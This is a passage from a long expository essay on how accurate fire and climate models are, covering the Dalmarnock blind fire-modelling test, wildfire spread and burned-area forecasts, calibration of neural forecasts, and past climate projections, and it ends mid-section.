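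Fire engineers regard the heat release rate, or the power of the fire, as the most important single quantity. The Edinburgh group calculated it from the air flowing through the openings, and found about 3 megawatts after flashover and 5 megawatts once the window was open. One run predicted twice as much, one came within 10 per cent, and the other eight were too low by 30 to 90 per cent. Two of the eight reached about the right power, but much too late. Before the window broke, the measured flows of air into and out of the room differed by up to 53 per cent, so the best run may not have been as close as it looked.

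The team behind that run did not recognise it as the best. Guillermo Rein recalled in a 2022 interview on the Fire Science Show (*Experiments that changed fire science pt. 1*) that the team had asked shortly before the deadline to withdraw it and submit others instead.

The height of the smoke layer matters most to people trying to escape, because it determines how much clear air is left above the floor. Rein described the predictions of this height as probably the worst of all. E1, the run that predicted the fire's power most closely, was within 30 per cent on the average temperature of the smoke but far off on the height of the layer. The predictions varied partly because each team chose its own definition of where the smoke layer began.

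Predictions for particular places in the room were poor as well. Predicted air temperatures at single points were wrong by up to about 80 per cent in either direction, more often too low, whereas the thermocouples were accurate to within 20 °C. While the fire was growing, even E1 gave local temperatures up to 200 per cent too high. After flashover, its average error fell to 25 per cent. The gauges on the instrumented wall measured incoming heat to within about 13 per cent before flashover and 5 per cent after. Predictions of that heat varied far more, especially early in the fire and low on the wall, and predictions of the wall's surface temperature varied even more.

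The fire itself was probably regular enough for a model to have done better. The Edinburgh group furnished another flat two floors below in the same way, but used less heptane, opened the windows and cut a large hole in one wall. Flashover still came within ten seconds of the time in the first test. The group had deliberately stood a bookcase next to the sofa to make the fire repeatable, so two tests do not show that every furnished room burns so regularly. They do suggest that the growth of small starting errors, the main obstacle in weather forecasting, was not the main obstacle here. Rein and colleagues attributed most of the scatter in the predictions to the inputs. Eight of the ten runs used the same program, but the modellers had to decide for themselves how easily each object would ignite and how fast it would burn.

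### Fitting the model afterwards

Wolfram Jahn, Rein and Torero then simulated the first five minutes again, with all the measurements available. *Modelling of the Growth Phase of Dalmarnock Fire Test One* describes how they ran many simulations, readjusting uncertain inputs until the results agreed acceptably with the data. The instruments could not measure the most important input, the fire's power before flashover, so the researchers had to reconstruct it from laboratory tests.

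The replica sofa in the original laboratory test had no blanket, and its fire was slow to spread past the armrest. When the researchers burned another sofa with a blanket, the fire grew about three times as fast. Jahn said in the interview that it had taken a year to find out that the blanket was why the simulations did not match.

This probably explains some of the blind errors too. Five of the ten blind runs used the laboratory measurement in some form. Three of those reached flashover far too late, and one never reached it. Three of the four early runs came from teams that had rejected the measurement as too slow or incomplete.

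The researchers produced two plausible estimates of how the fire's power changed over time. They made the lower one by adding an estimate of the blanket's heat to the original laboratory curve, and took the upper one from the new test. With these inputs, the prediction errors for the growth phase shrank, though much less for single places than for the average.

| Quantity, before flashover | Error in blind runs | Error after tuning |
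|---|---|---|
| Average temperature of the hot layer | 20 to 500% | 10 to 50% |
| Temperature at particular places | 20 to 800% | 20 to 200% |

The worst remaining errors were close to the flames, where simulated temperatures about a metre and a half from the fire were still badly wrong at 150 seconds. In the hot smoke near the middle of the room, the simulated temperatures agreed with the thermocouples to within measurement error. In an earlier report on this work, *Posteriori Modelling of Fire Test One*, Jahn, Rein and Torero (2007) wrote that they had matched the average temperature of the hot layer with relatively little effort. To reproduce the layering of the air or the position of the flames, they had to adjust a great many poorly known values, and the simulation still did not agree well with most measurements.

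Some of the agreement may have come from errors that cancelled each other out. When the researchers tried cells of 5, 10, 15 and 20 centimetres, the two coarser grids matched the thermocouple readings better than the two finer ones, although a finer grid should represent the flow more accurately. They chose 10 centimetres, partly because a common rule for resolving the rising hot gases required cells smaller than 11 centimetres.

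### Temperatures from a known fire, and the fire itself

The average temperature is easier to predict because energy is conserved. All the heat that a fire releases must warm the air and smoke, soak into the walls and furniture, or leave through the openings. If the modeller specifies how much heat is released at each moment, the program only has to work out where it goes. Errors in where the heat goes partly cancel in an average over the whole smoke layer, but not at a single thermocouple.

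Jahn, Rein and Torero, in *The Effect of Model Parameters on the Simulation of Fire Dynamics*, tested how the area of the fire affects a simulation's predictions. In one simulation they spread the fire over the whole sofa. In another they released the same power from only a third of it, since video of the test showed the flames staying mostly near the basket. The average temperature of the hot layer hardly changed, but the surface temperature of the nearby bookcase changed considerably.

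The difference comes mainly from the height of the flames. The researchers used a standard formula that relates this height to the power and width of a fire. Rearranged, it reads:

L = 0.23 × Q^(2/5) − 1.02 × D

L is the flame height in metres, Q the power in kilowatts and D the diameter of the burning area in metres. The burning blanket gave off roughly 150 kilowatts over an area about 0.6 metres across, so the formula gives flames 1.1 metres high, close to the one metre seen on camera. If the same 150 kilowatts came from three times the area, D would be 1.04 metres and the flames would be about 0.65 metres high. The fire would release heat into the room at the same rate in both cases, but a bookcase beside the taller flames would receive more radiation.

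Whether the bookcase then catches fire depends on its materials. Its bottom shelf held thin plastic boxes. They warm at a rate equal to the net heat each square metre receives each second, divided by the heat needed to warm that square metre by one degree. Jahn and colleagues found that halving the heat needed per degree changed the simulated surface temperature by up to 40 per cent. Changing the share of radiation that the surface absorbs from 0.4 to 1 changed it by more than 60 per cent. The surface peaked at 150 °C when the flames were assumed to radiate none of the fire's power, at 225 °C with the usual value of 35 per cent, and at 330 °C with 70 per cent.

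These differences matter because ignition has a threshold. One of the blind teams assumed that plastics ignite at 200 °C, so a bookcase that reached 225 °C would catch fire and one that reached 150 °C would not. In the real room, flashover came 25 seconds after the bookcase ignited. An error of tens of degrees on one surface can therefore delay the predicted flashover by many minutes or prevent it.

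After flashover, which object burns next no longer matters much, because nearly everything is already alight and the air supply limits the fire. Burning most common materials releases about 3 megajoules for each kilogram of air consumed, so a 3-megawatt fire needs about a kilogram of air per second. The size of the openings determines how fast air can enter, and simple hand calculations based on the openings agreed well with the measured power. The blind predictions were also most accurate after the window broke, and the teams knew when that happened.

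The model's prediction is therefore conditional. If a sofa burns with a stated power over a stated area, the model can calculate roughly how hot the smoke will become. Like Lorenz's example of doubled carbon dioxide, the prediction leaves open whether the condition will be met. The developers of the zone model at NIST, the United States standards institute, described their method as predicting "some of the consequences resulting from a specified fire". Jahn likewise distinguishes fire modelling from "fire consequence modelling".

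The heat release rate is an aggregate, the sum of the heat from every burning object in the room, yet the teams predicted it badly. Adding up the objects did not help much because one bookcase could determine the total. Rein's group cites a 2008 exercise on a fire in a small hotel room, in which the predictions of ten different models scattered significantly around the measurements even though the modellers were given the measured heat release rate.

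### What engineers can do with such a model

Rein and colleagues concluded that models could not yet predict how a fire grows in a realistic room, but could calculate conditions away from the flames once the growth was known. Some reviewers objected that everyone already knew this, and Rein answered that no published study had shown it. At least two earlier groups had compared their predictions but kept the results private because they feared damage to the field. Other critics blamed the errors on "user effects", meaning mistakes by the people running the program. Rein rejected the term because every engineering prediction requires somebody to choose the inputs.

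A stronger reply is that engineers can design a building without forecasting any actual fire. They can assume a fire at least as severe as any that is likely, calculate its smoke and heat, and add a safety margin. In some countries, including Sweden and New Zealand, official guidance specifies how fast the assumed fire should grow and how powerful it should become. Rein's group, which had not tested design practice, largely accepted this. They thought crude predictions could be good enough for some engineering problems if the method was conservative and the safety factors were suitable.

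The reply works as long as the margin is larger than the error, and engineers need blind tests to measure the error. A margin on the fire's power may also fail to cover other quantities, as the smoke height in run E1 shows. When the power is unknown, Rein and colleagues recommend running the model with both a lower and an upper estimate and reporting the range.

Investigators of accidental fires cannot use the design argument, because they want to know what happened. Jahn once testified in a trial about when a fire had started, and the opposing lawyer quoted the Dalmarnock study to argue that such modelling was unreliable. Jahn replied that in this case the fire's power was known and only its consequences had to be calculated. The Dalmarnock results support his answer when the evidence establishes the fire's power that well.

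Jahn said in the 2022 interview that blind prediction of a fire's development was still impossible, despite many improvements in the models. Much of the field's shared testing now focuses on smaller problems. A working group of the International Association for Fire Safety Science (IAFSS) begins with elementary cases and moves gradually towards realistic ones. The target cases listed by the Fire Safety Research Institute (FSRI) in the United States include pool fires, a gas burner and a pair of facing plastic panels, for which modellers try to predict the total heat release rate. The panel case involves the same problem that the Dalmarnock teams failed to solve, but with one known material and a simple shape.

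Recent work has found that fires in whole rooms are difficult to model even when the aim is not a blind forecast. In *Assessment of the Performance of FireFOAM in Simulating a Real-Scale Fire Scenario*, Zamorano, Calderon and colleagues simulated the Edinburgh Tall Building Fire Test I, an experiment with a large fire in an enclosed space. Their simulated heat release rate deviated from theory by up to 20 per cent. In *Compartment fires*, Beji, Fateh and colleagues (2024) call for significant advances in modelling fires that are short of air, the heating of a building's structure, and the effect of water-based systems such as sprinklers. During the 2022 interview, the programme's host, Wojciech Węgrzyński, offered to find funding for a new experiment if ten groups of modellers submitted their predictions in advance.

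## Wildfires: the path of one fire and the area burned in a region

Predicting a wildfire is in some ways like predicting the Dalmarnock fire. Modellers again have to work out how a fire will grow through fuel that nobody has measured exactly, but they also have to account for wind and slope. Fire crews cannot wait a day for a detailed simulation, so the models they use calculate how fast the fire's edge will advance without simulating the flames themselves. Other models predict the total area that burns in a region in a year, often without representing individual fires.

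### From fuel, slope and wind to a perimeter

The most widely used equation for the speed of a fire dates from 1972 and is the work of Richard Rothermel of the US Forest Service. *A Simulation-Grounded Agentic VLM Framework for Wildfire Monitoring and Reporting* (2026), which uses it to simulate fires, lists its terms. They fit together like this:

R = I × ξ × (1 + w + s) / (ρ × ε × Q)

R is the rate of spread. The top of the fraction is the heat that reaches unburnt fuel. I is the heat that each square metre of burning fuel gives off per second, and ξ is the share of it that goes into the fuel ahead. w increases the heat reaching that fuel when wind blows in the fire's direction of travel, and s increases it when the ground slopes uphill. The bottom of the fraction is the heat needed to ignite a cubic metre of the fuel bed. It depends on the dry mass of fuel per cubic metre (ρ), the fraction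 of the fuel that must heat up before it ignites (ε), and the heat each kilogram needs (Q), which rises with moisture. Dividing heat per square metre per second by heat per cubic metre gives a speed in metres per second.

A simulator then has to turn speeds into a map. *A Comparison between FARSITE and FOREFIRE* (Paugam, Sánchez and colleagues, 2025) describes how two programs do this. Both represent the edge of the fire as a chain of markers. FARSITE, a long-established American program, treats each marker as the source of a small fire that spreads as an ellipse. The outer edge of all the ellipses becomes the next perimeter. FOREFIRE, a newer open-source program, moves each marker at right angles to the front.

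Errors in a fire's predicted speed lead to larger percentage errors in its predicted area. If a fire keeps its shape as it grows, its area after a given time is proportional to the square of its speed, so a model that predicts half the actual speed will predict a quarter of the actual area.

Paugam and colleagues ran both programs on a fire that burned about 1,743 hectares near El Pont de Vilomara in Catalonia on 17 July 2022. Although both programs use Rothermel's equation, the simulated fire spread too slowly in FARSITE and too fast in FOREFIRE. One difference was that FOREFIRE included only the finest dead fuel, whereas FARSITE also included larger dead pieces and living plants. The researchers had to multiply FOREFIRE's speeds by 0.2 to make its fire reach a housing estate 3.2 kilometres away at the right time. Even with this correction, the simulated front was ahead of the real one at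 earlier times.

Coupling FOREFIRE to a weather model improved the match along the way. In the coupled run, the rising smoke drew in air and changed the wind at the fire front. This run needed an even smaller multiplier, 0.1, and fed local wind into an equation designed for the wind in the surroundings. All these adjustments used the known outcome, so none of the runs was a blind prediction.

### How accurate the predicted speeds are

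Cruz and Alexander (2013), in *Uncertainty associated with model predictions of surface and crown fire rates*, collected 49 datasets that compared predicted and measured speeds of fire spread, using only fires that had not been used to build the model being tested. The datasets contained 1,278 observations from grassland, shrubland and several kinds of forest. Only 35 predictions, or 3 per cent, were exact, which Cruz and Alexander defined as within 2.5 per cent of the measured speed. The average percentage error ranged from 20 per cent in the best datasets to 310 per cent in the worst, and was between 51 and 75 per cent in about half of them. In 64 per cent of cases the model predicted that the fire would spread more slowly than it did, which is the more dangerous mistake for people in its path.

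No model could reliably meet the standard behind the 3 per cent figure, so the result is less bad than it sounds. Even in laboratory fires with matching fuel and constant conditions, speeds vary by as much as 20 per cent for no known reason. Cruz and Alexander suggested an average error of 35 per cent as a reasonable standard for research with good input data, and the predictions for eight of the 49 datasets met it.

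The extreme percentages also need care, as four of the datasets show.

| Fires | Measured speeds (metres per minute) | Average error (metres per minute) | Average error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 experimental fires, hardwood forest | 0.1 to 2.5 | 0.09 | 20 |
| 8 prescribed fires, bear clover | 0.3 to 15.2 | 2.17 | 310 |
| 11 experimental crown fires, conifer forest | 15.8 to 69.8 | 23.4 | 54 |
| 58 experimental fires, spinifex grassland | 4.3 to 66.6 | 43.4 | 217 |

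The 310 per cent error is about two metres a minute, because some of those fires were barely moving. The 54 per cent error for the crown fires, which burn through the treetops, is 1.4 kilometres an hour, which would matter far more to an evacuation.

A fire's speed is an average of rates that vary widely. In shrubland experiments over 200 to 400 metres, the fastest spread was 1.8 to 5.9 times the mean. *Models of Wildland Fire and Ember Spread* (2026) describes the rate of spread as "not a single number, but a stochastic process", since the fire changes the wind that drives it. Cruz and Alexander report that forecasts for runs of 15 to 30 minutes, based on the average wind, are more accurate than forecasts for one to three minutes based on wind measured nearby, a result they call apparently paradoxical. The longer forecasts are more accurate because gusts and lulls largely cancel over that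 time, while over two minutes a gust measured at the wind gauge may not occur at the fire.

Averaging for longer cannot cancel an error that lasts for the whole run, such as a wrong fuel map. The best results in the 2013 survey came from experimental and prescribed fires where researchers had measured the fuel and weather on site. One model for crown fires had an average error of 26 per cent in experiments and about 50 per cent in wildfires. However, two models showed no visible loss of accuracy when applied to wildfires that spread much faster than any fire used to build them.

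Cardil and colleagues later tested such models under working conditions in *Performance of operational fire spread models in California*, simulating 1,853 fires from October 2019 to November 2021. The program ran automatically with forecast weather, and nobody adjusted its inputs. The researchers compared the predicted average speed of each fire, over up to its first eight hours, with satellite and drone observations that were often updated every 15 minutes. The average error was 47 per cent overall. It was 26 per cent in shrubs, 38 in grass, 39 in mixed grass and shrubs, and about 67 in timber, where the models mostly underestimated the speed.

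Fuel type contributed most to the bias, followed by wind speed. When Cardil's team tuned the timber fuel descriptions, the error for timber fell to 37 per cent, but they measured it on the same fires they had used for tuning. Cardil works for Technosylva, the company that produced the fuel maps, and the team judged the models accurate enough for real-time use. The average error of 47 per cent is within the range of the older datasets, so the study provides little evidence that better maps and weather forecasts had greatly improved accuracy by 2021.

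Newer equations may be more accurate. In *ADfiRe* (Vogiatzoglou et al., 2026), a model based on the transport of heat came much closer than Rothermel's equation to the measured speeds of a set of experimental fires and to the heat released along each metre of the front. Whether the model is also more accurate for wildfires depends on the inputs, which are much less certain than in experiments.

Errors in different weather inputs also affect different parts of a fire forecast. Penman, Ababei and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of weather forecast errors on fire growth model projections*, ran two simulators for the Australian state of Victoria with both observed and forecast weather. Large errors in forecast wind speed and temperature made the predicted fires too big, while large errors in wind direction put them in the wrong place. A forecast can therefore have roughly the right burned area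 and still show the fire heading towards the wrong town. In the most severe fire weather, however, the forecasts also underestimated the size.

Forecasts of wildfire spread often fail when a fire suddenly advances. *Short-term forecasting of wildfire spread* (2026) used the 2017 Haypress fire to test a model in which fire spreads between neighbouring cells like an infection. In an interval when the perimeter changed little, the forecast matched it closely and reproduced some unburnt islands. A forecast made before a large expansion predicted the main direction of spread but underestimated how far the fire would go.

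### The same forest burned a thousand times

A real fire burns only once, so a forecast may fail because it was poor or because the fire happened to take an unlikely course. In *Has the Deep Neural Network Learned the Stochastic Process?*, Kumar, Kang and colleagues (2024) separated these two possibilities by simulating a forest fire 1,000 times from the same ignition.

The simulated forest is a grid of 64 by 64 cells, some with trees and some empty. A cell with trees gains heat from any of its eight neighbours that are burning. Once its heat passes a threshold, it ignites with a fixed probability. The researchers define the level of randomness as 100 minus this probability in per cent, so level 0 means certain ignition and level 20 means an 80 per cent chance. The trees and the ignition points are the same in every run.

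At level 0, all 1,000 fires are identical. At higher levels they take different routes, and a cell that burns early in one run may not burn at all in another. The share of runs in which a cell is burning at a given time is its probability of burning then. A map of these probabilities looks like a cloud around the ignition points, and no single fire resembles it. But the map is stable, and a forecaster could in principle learn it.

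Adding randomness made the total burned vary from run to run, as cells that burned unexpectedly did not fully make up for others that unexpectedly survived. Kumar and colleagues measured the total by counting the unburnt trees. Every run starts with the same number of trees, so this count has the same variance as the number that have caught fire. The variance was zero at level 0, generally grew with the level of randomness, and peaked at level 20. It fell at higher levels because the fires tended to die out.

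The peak occurs because fire has to pass from cell to cell. When ignition is nearly certain, the fire gets around any cell that fails to ignite, and every run burns much the same area. The totals are also similar when ignition is unlikely, because nearly every fire stops early. In between, a few cells can determine whether a fire stops in a corner or crosses the grid, so predicting the total is about as hard as predicting whether those cells ignite.

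Physicists know this behaviour from percolation theory, which studies when random connections form a path across a grid. *Universal scaling of forest fire propagation* (2008) found the same kind of threshold in a fire model where heat also radiates beyond the nearest neighbours. The fluctuations are largest at the threshold because the largest burned cluster is held together by critical links, and cutting one of them stops the fire.

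Kumar and colleagues nevertheless use the central limit theorem to describe the total. Under the theorem's basic form, the sum of many independent random quantities follows a bell curve that is narrow compared with the sum. They apply the theorem because the grid has thousands of cells, but in the same paper they describe the cells as interdependent.

Suppose all 4,096 cells hold trees and each has a 50 per cent chance of burning. The number of cells that burn then has a mean of 2,048. Its standard deviation is only 32 if the cells burn independently, but 2,048 if they all burn or all survive together. The map of probabilities shows 50 per cent in every cell in both cases, so it cannot be used to work out how uncertain the total is.

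The simulated fires lie between these extremes. Versions of the theorem allow some dependence, provided that distant cells burn almost independently. They may do so when the fire spreads easily. Near the threshold they probably don't, because if the fire dies in its first few steps, none of them burn. The totals may then fall into two groups, small fires and large ones, with few runs near the mean. The average of Smith's ensemble for Lorenz's system similarly lay between the wings. Kumar and colleagues calculated the mean and variance directly from their 1,000 runs, so the peak at level 20 does not depend on the totals following a bell curve.

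Real fires may also have a threshold, though not at level 20, which the researchers chose for control rather than realism. Sullivan's *A review of wildland fire spread modelling, 1990-present 3* (2007) cites satellite studies in which burn scars had a fractal dimension of about 1.9. Fractal dimension measures how completely a ragged shape fills the plane, and percolation theory gives nearly the same value for clusters at the threshold. *Percolation in real Wildfires* compared burn scars with such clusters and concluded that the pattern did not come from the vegetation present before the fire. However, Sullivan also reports a laboratory test in which percolation theory matched the fires qualitatively but not quantitatively. The experimenters judged rules based only on nearest neighbours too naive for actual wildfires.

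*Random Forest-Informed Cellular Automaton for Large-Scale Wildfire Spread Modelling* (2026) supports that judgement. It started several grid models from the first day's fire line of a 2023 fire. Two models that relied on spread between neighbouring cells missed nearly 6,000 square kilometres of the burned area. The overlap between their predictions and the real fire was less than 5 per cent of the area covered by either. For a version guided by a machine-learned map of where fire was likely, the overlap was 98 per cent. Most of the improvement came from the map, since strengthening the spread between cells made the predicted area too large.

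### Judging a forecast when there is only one outcome

Kumar and colleagues argue that a forecast should be judged on its calibration as well as on how well it matches the one fire that happened, because even a model that had learned the true probabilities would miss much of any single map. Their calibration measure groups cells by predicted probability, compares that probability with the share of cells in the group that burned, and averages the differences. It doesn't require repeated fires, because it pools many cells with similar forecasts.

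One test of the idea used neural networks, each trained on simulated fires at one level of randomness. Each network received the first 10 steps of a fire and predicted the next 50. When networks trained at levels 10 and 20 forecast fires at level 20, a standard measure of how well they identified burning cells declined in the same way for both. Calibration error stayed low only for the network trained at level 20, so this measure revealed a difference in the rules of spread that the other missed.

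A forecast can be perfectly calibrated without showing where the fire will go. This happens, for example, if it gives every cell a 30 per cent chance of burning and 30 per cent of the cells burn. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that a model that has learned the process must have a low calibration error, but that a low error does not prove the model has learned it. They also note that the measure does not reward sharp forecasts, which give probabilities close to 0 or 100 per cent. The general theory of scoring forecasts covers measures that do.

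The weakness affects their test on real fires. They re-examined a neural network that predicts the next day's fire in the United States on a grid of one-kilometre squares, and sorted 1,689 test cases by how much the fire overlapped from one day to the next. In 836 cases there was almost no overlap. The network found only 3 per cent of the burning squares in those cases, yet its calibration error was 0.005, lower than the 0.012 for all cases. The researchers' explanation is that calibration doesn't measure how well a forecast matches the outcome. A simpler explanation is that very few squares were burning. If one square in 200 burns, a forecast of no fire anywhere has a calibration error of 0.005.

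Kumar and colleagues posted the first version of this work in February 2024 and published it at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2025. Some later work on next-day forecasts combines measures. *Modular Deep Learning Mechanisms for Auditable Next-Day Wildfire Spread Prediction* (2026) reports both calibration error and the Brier score, the average squared error of the probabilities, because calibration alone does not measure overall quality. *DailyWildfireCAN* (2026), a set of Canadian fires for testing models, handles near misses differently, by also measuring accuracy with different tolerances at the fire's boundary.

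Scores from different papers are hard to compare. *FireSenseNet* (2026) re-scored three networks, counting the previous day's fire as part of the correct answer and squares of unknown status as unburnt. This raised a widely used accuracy score by 44 to 50 per cent, although the forecasts had not changed, and weaker models' scores rose most.

To estimate the likely range of the total area burned, a forecaster needs an ensemble of whole simulated fires, because separate probabilities for each cell don't show which cells burn together. *Probabilistic Forecasting of Localized Wildfire Spread Based on Conditional Flow Matching* (2026) generates such an ensemble with a neural network. In 12 wildfire cases, the simulations of a fire usually differed most along its advancing front, so the main uncertainty was how far the fire would spread.

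### How much of a region burns in a year

The area burned in a region each year is the sum of many fires, most of which start separately. A dry summer dries the fuel for all of them, so they are not independent. This makes the total more variable, but it also lets forecasters use dryness to help predict it.

The usual measure of dryness is the vapour pressure deficit, the difference between the water vapour that air can hold and the amount it does hold. When the deficit is large, the air draws moisture out of plants and dead wood. *Record-setting climate enabled the extraordinary 2020 fire season* (Higuera and Abatzoglou, 2021) reports that the deficit alone explains 56 per cent of the variability in the area burned each year in the western United States since 1984. The 2020 season fitted the pattern, ranking second in the record for both dryness and burned area.

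For a straight-line relation, explaining 56 per cent of the variance corresponds to a correlation of about 0.75. Taking dryness into account reduces the scatter by only a third. The relation is therefore much better for separating bad years from mild ones than for predicting the area burned in a particular year. It also requires knowing how dry the summer is, which a forecast made in spring would first have to predict.

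More detailed information about dryness adds little to explaining a region's annual burned area. In *Correlations between components of the water balance and burned area*, Williams, Seager and colleagues studied forests in the southwestern United States from 1984 to 2013. They found that the vapour pressure deficit in spring and summer tracked annual burned area at least as well as 14 other measures of drought, including some that explicitly represent fuel moisture. *Influence of Time Averaging of Climate Data* found that monthly data are enough to relate the deficit to annual burned area, although conclusions about its day-to-day effect may depend on how researchers calculate it. A crew at one fire needs finer detail, such as the wind within the hour.

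Dryness also links burned area to climate change. Abatzoglou and Williams (2016) found that human-caused increases in temperature and vapour pressure deficit had significantly dried fuels across the western United States. Other likely reasons they list for the increase in forest fires are settlement, natural climate variability and past firefighting, which lets fuel build up.

### Why the totals are still hard to predict

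In western forests, burned area rises exponentially with dryness, so the same error in a dryness forecast produces a larger error in predicted area in a dry year than in a wet one. *Rapid growth of large forest fires drives the exponential response* (Juang, Williams and colleagues, 2022) traces the exponential rise to the growth of individual fires. The number of fires and their duration increase only in proportion to dryness, but a large fire has a longer edge from which to spread, so its growth compounds.

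A hypothetical fire that grows by 20 per cent a day becomes 38 times larger in 20 days. If drier fuel raises the daily growth to 25 per cent, the fire becomes 87 times larger in the same time. This modest change in daily growth more than doubles the final area, and the effect increases the longer a fire lasts.

A few large fires therefore dominate the total. Juang and colleagues found that the largest 10 per cent of each year's forest fires account for about two-thirds of the increase in burned area between 1984 and 2019. Speeds are also very uneven in Cardil's Californian data, where the average was 0.55 kilometres an hour but one fire in a hundred kept up 2.91 or more. When fire sizes are this unequal, adding more fires steadies the total much more slowly than if they were similar.

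Local events can determine whether a fire becomes one of the few large ones. Taylor, Woolford and colleagues (2013), in *Wildfire Prediction to Inform Fire Management*, report that in Canada typically fewer than 5 per cent of fires escape the first attempt to put them out. An unexpected gust or a late crew can let a fire escape, and that single fire may then account for a large part of the area burned that year. The number of new fires also varies widely, since one lightning storm can start tens or hundreds of them within hours. Taylor and colleagues say that the days with the most lightning fires are hard to predict, and these are the days when fire services may not have enough crews.

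The link between dryness and area burned also has geographical limits. Higuera and Abatzoglou describe it as strongest where there is always enough vegetation to burn. In sparse grassland, a dry year can mean less grass and so less fire. Rainfall trends also matter. Taylor and colleagues cite studies in which burned area increased in Canada as a whole during the twentieth century but decreased in many parts of British Columbia, where precipitation had increased. A prediction based on warming alone would have been wrong about the direction of change in those areas.

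Worldwide, the annual total looks steadier. Taylor and colleagues quote satellite estimates of between 3.31 and 4.31 million square kilometres a year for 1997 to 2008, so the highest total was only 30 per cent above the lowest. Much of this area is tropical savanna, which burns often. But a total that varies little from year to year can still have a trend that is hard to predict. In 2017, Andela and colleagues, whom Paugam and colleagues cite, reported a human-driven decline in global burned area, while fires in western American forests were increasing. Global models that simulate vegetation and fire together produce different trends, partly because they represent farming and firefighting differently. A forecast of the world's burned area in 2050 therefore depends on how people will use the land as well as on how dry it will be.

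## Climate models: right about global warming, wrong about parts of the pattern

The dryness of forests in 2050 will depend partly on how much the planet has warmed by then. Climate modellers have published projections of that warming since 1970, long enough for researchers to compare them with thermometer records. The projections of global mean surface temperature have been good. But for the past four decades, most models simulate more warming in the eastern tropical Pacific than in the west, whereas the east cooled relative to the west.

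### The energy budget of the whole planet

The Earth gains energy from sunlight and loses it by radiating heat to space. Winds and ocean currents move huge amounts of heat around, but these transfers cancel out over the whole planet because the heat one place loses goes to another. For much the same reason, errors in predicting where the heat went at Dalmarnock mattered less for the average smoke temperature than for the temperatures at single thermocouples.

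A short equation describes the budget:

N = F − k × T

F is the forcing, measured here as the extra energy that each square metre of the planet retains, in watts, because of a change such as added carbon dioxide. T is the warming since that change. The feedback strength, k, is the extra energy a square metre loses for each degree of warming. N is the rate at which the planet is still gaining heat. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, uses this framework. The IPCC's *Box 7.1, Figure 1* illustrates it with a doubling of carbon dioxide, after which the imbalance starts high and shrinks as the surface warms. Warming stops when N reaches zero, so the final warming is:

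T = F / k

For doubled carbon dioxide, F is about 3.9 watts per square metre, the IPCC's 2021 value as quoted in *Climate Sensitivity and Feedbacks*. If the planet responded only by radiating more heat as it warmed, k would be 3.2, the value in the IPCC's *Figure 7.20*, and the final warming would be 1.2 °C. But warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps heat, and a warmer planet has less snow and ice to reflect sunlight. Effects like these reduce k. If k is 1.3, the final warming is 3.9 / 1.3 = 3.0 °C.

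Most of the uncertainty lies in k. Because the calculation divides by k, reducing k by 0.3 changes the answer more (to 3.9 °C) than raising it by 0.3 does (to 2.4 °C). Models disagree mainly because of clouds, according to *Cloud forcing*, an encyclopaedia article that draws on the IPCC's assessment. Changes in clouds amplify warming strongly in some models and only weakly in others.

The ocean adds uncertainty about timing. While it is still taking up heat, N is above zero and the warming so far is (F − N) / k. With doubled carbon dioxide and N at 1, that gives 2.2 °C instead of 3.0. For projections over decades, scientists therefore often use the transient climate response, which is the warming when steadily rising carbon dioxide reaches twice its original level.

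The budget explains why the average temperature must respond to forcing, but it doesn't give the value of k. Similarly, the relations between averages in Lorenz's system held on every trajectory, but finding the average of z required running the model. The climate result is also a prediction of the second kind, conditional on the forcing, so it can't be used to predict which years will be the warmest.

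### Projections made before the warming happened

Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001 with the temperatures measured from each one's publication until 2017, or until the projection ended. Like the Dalmarnock predictions, these projections were blind, because they were published before those temperatures were measured. The earliest came from simple energy-budget calculations. At the time, scientists thought the world had been cooling for several decades, so extending the recent trend would have wrongly predicted further cooling.

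Ten of the 17 projections were consistent with the observed rate of warming, meaning that the 95 per cent range for the difference between the projected and observed rates included zero. Four projected too much warming and three too little.

A projection can fail because the model responds wrongly to greenhouse gases or because the modeller guessed future emissions wrongly. RealClimate (2019), a website run by climate scientists, pointed out that some projections assumed 450 parts per million of carbon dioxide in 2020, which would have made them too warm even with perfect physics. To separate the two errors, Hausfather's team related warming to forcing instead of to time. They did not run the old models again. In essence, they calculated the following for each projection and for the observations:

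implied response = 3.7 × (change in temperature) / (change in human-caused forcing)

The figure of 3.7 watts per square metre is an older estimate of the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide. On this measure, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations.

The best-known case is the projections that James Hansen and colleagues at NASA published in 1988, which featured in testimony to the US Congress. Their middle scenario, which they considered the most plausible, overestimated later warming by about 54 per cent, partly because its forcing grew 27 per cent faster than the real forcing. The excess forcing came mainly from assuming too much methane and too many halocarbons, a group of industrial gases. The model's warming per unit of forcing was about 21 per cent too high (1.54 / 1.27 = 1.21), which is within the uncertainty.

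The same correction made some projections look worse. The team scored each projection on a scale where 1 meant perfect agreement, 0 meant it did no better than a forecast of no change, and a negative score meant it did worse than that forecast.

| Projection | Skill for warming over time | Skill for warming per unit of forcing |
|---|---|---|
| Mitchell, 1970 | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| Manabe, 1970 | 0.84 | 0.51 |
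| Sawyer, 1972 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Hansen and colleagues, 1988, middle scenario | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| IPCC, 1990 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

Mitchell and Manabe assumed that the atmosphere adjusts to forcing at once, which ignored the heat the ocean absorbs and made the response too strong. They also counted only carbon dioxide, which made the forcing too weak. The two errors largely cancelled, so the predicted temperatures were close to the real ones.

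Average skill across all 17 projections was 0.69 on both measures, so it did not rise when the number of matches rose from ten to 14. Some of the extra matches may reflect wider error margins, since nobody knows the actual forcing exactly and a wide margin is easier to hit. A forecast of no change is also easy to beat once warming is under way, so a continuation of the existing trend would have been a harder test for the projections of the 1990s. Still, Hausfather and colleagues found no sign that the models as a group had overestimated or underestimated warming, even though the comparison would make the modelled trends about 7 per cent higher, because the models gave air temperatures everywhere while the observations used sea surface temperatures over the ocean.

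### Newer models and the record heat

Global temperature set a record in 2023 and another in 2024, when it reached 1.47 °C above the average for 1850 to 1900. These figures come from *Confronting Earth System Model trends with observations* (Simpson, Shaw and colleagues, 2025), a review of how well models reproduce past trends. The records raised the question of whether the world is warming faster than models projected.

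In December 2025, Hausfather compared climate models with observations up to that October. Skeptical Science republished the article as *Comparing climate models with observations*. It covers three generations of models from the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), in which research centres around the world run the same experiments. The model ranges in the table span the 5th to 95th percentiles of the simulated trends.

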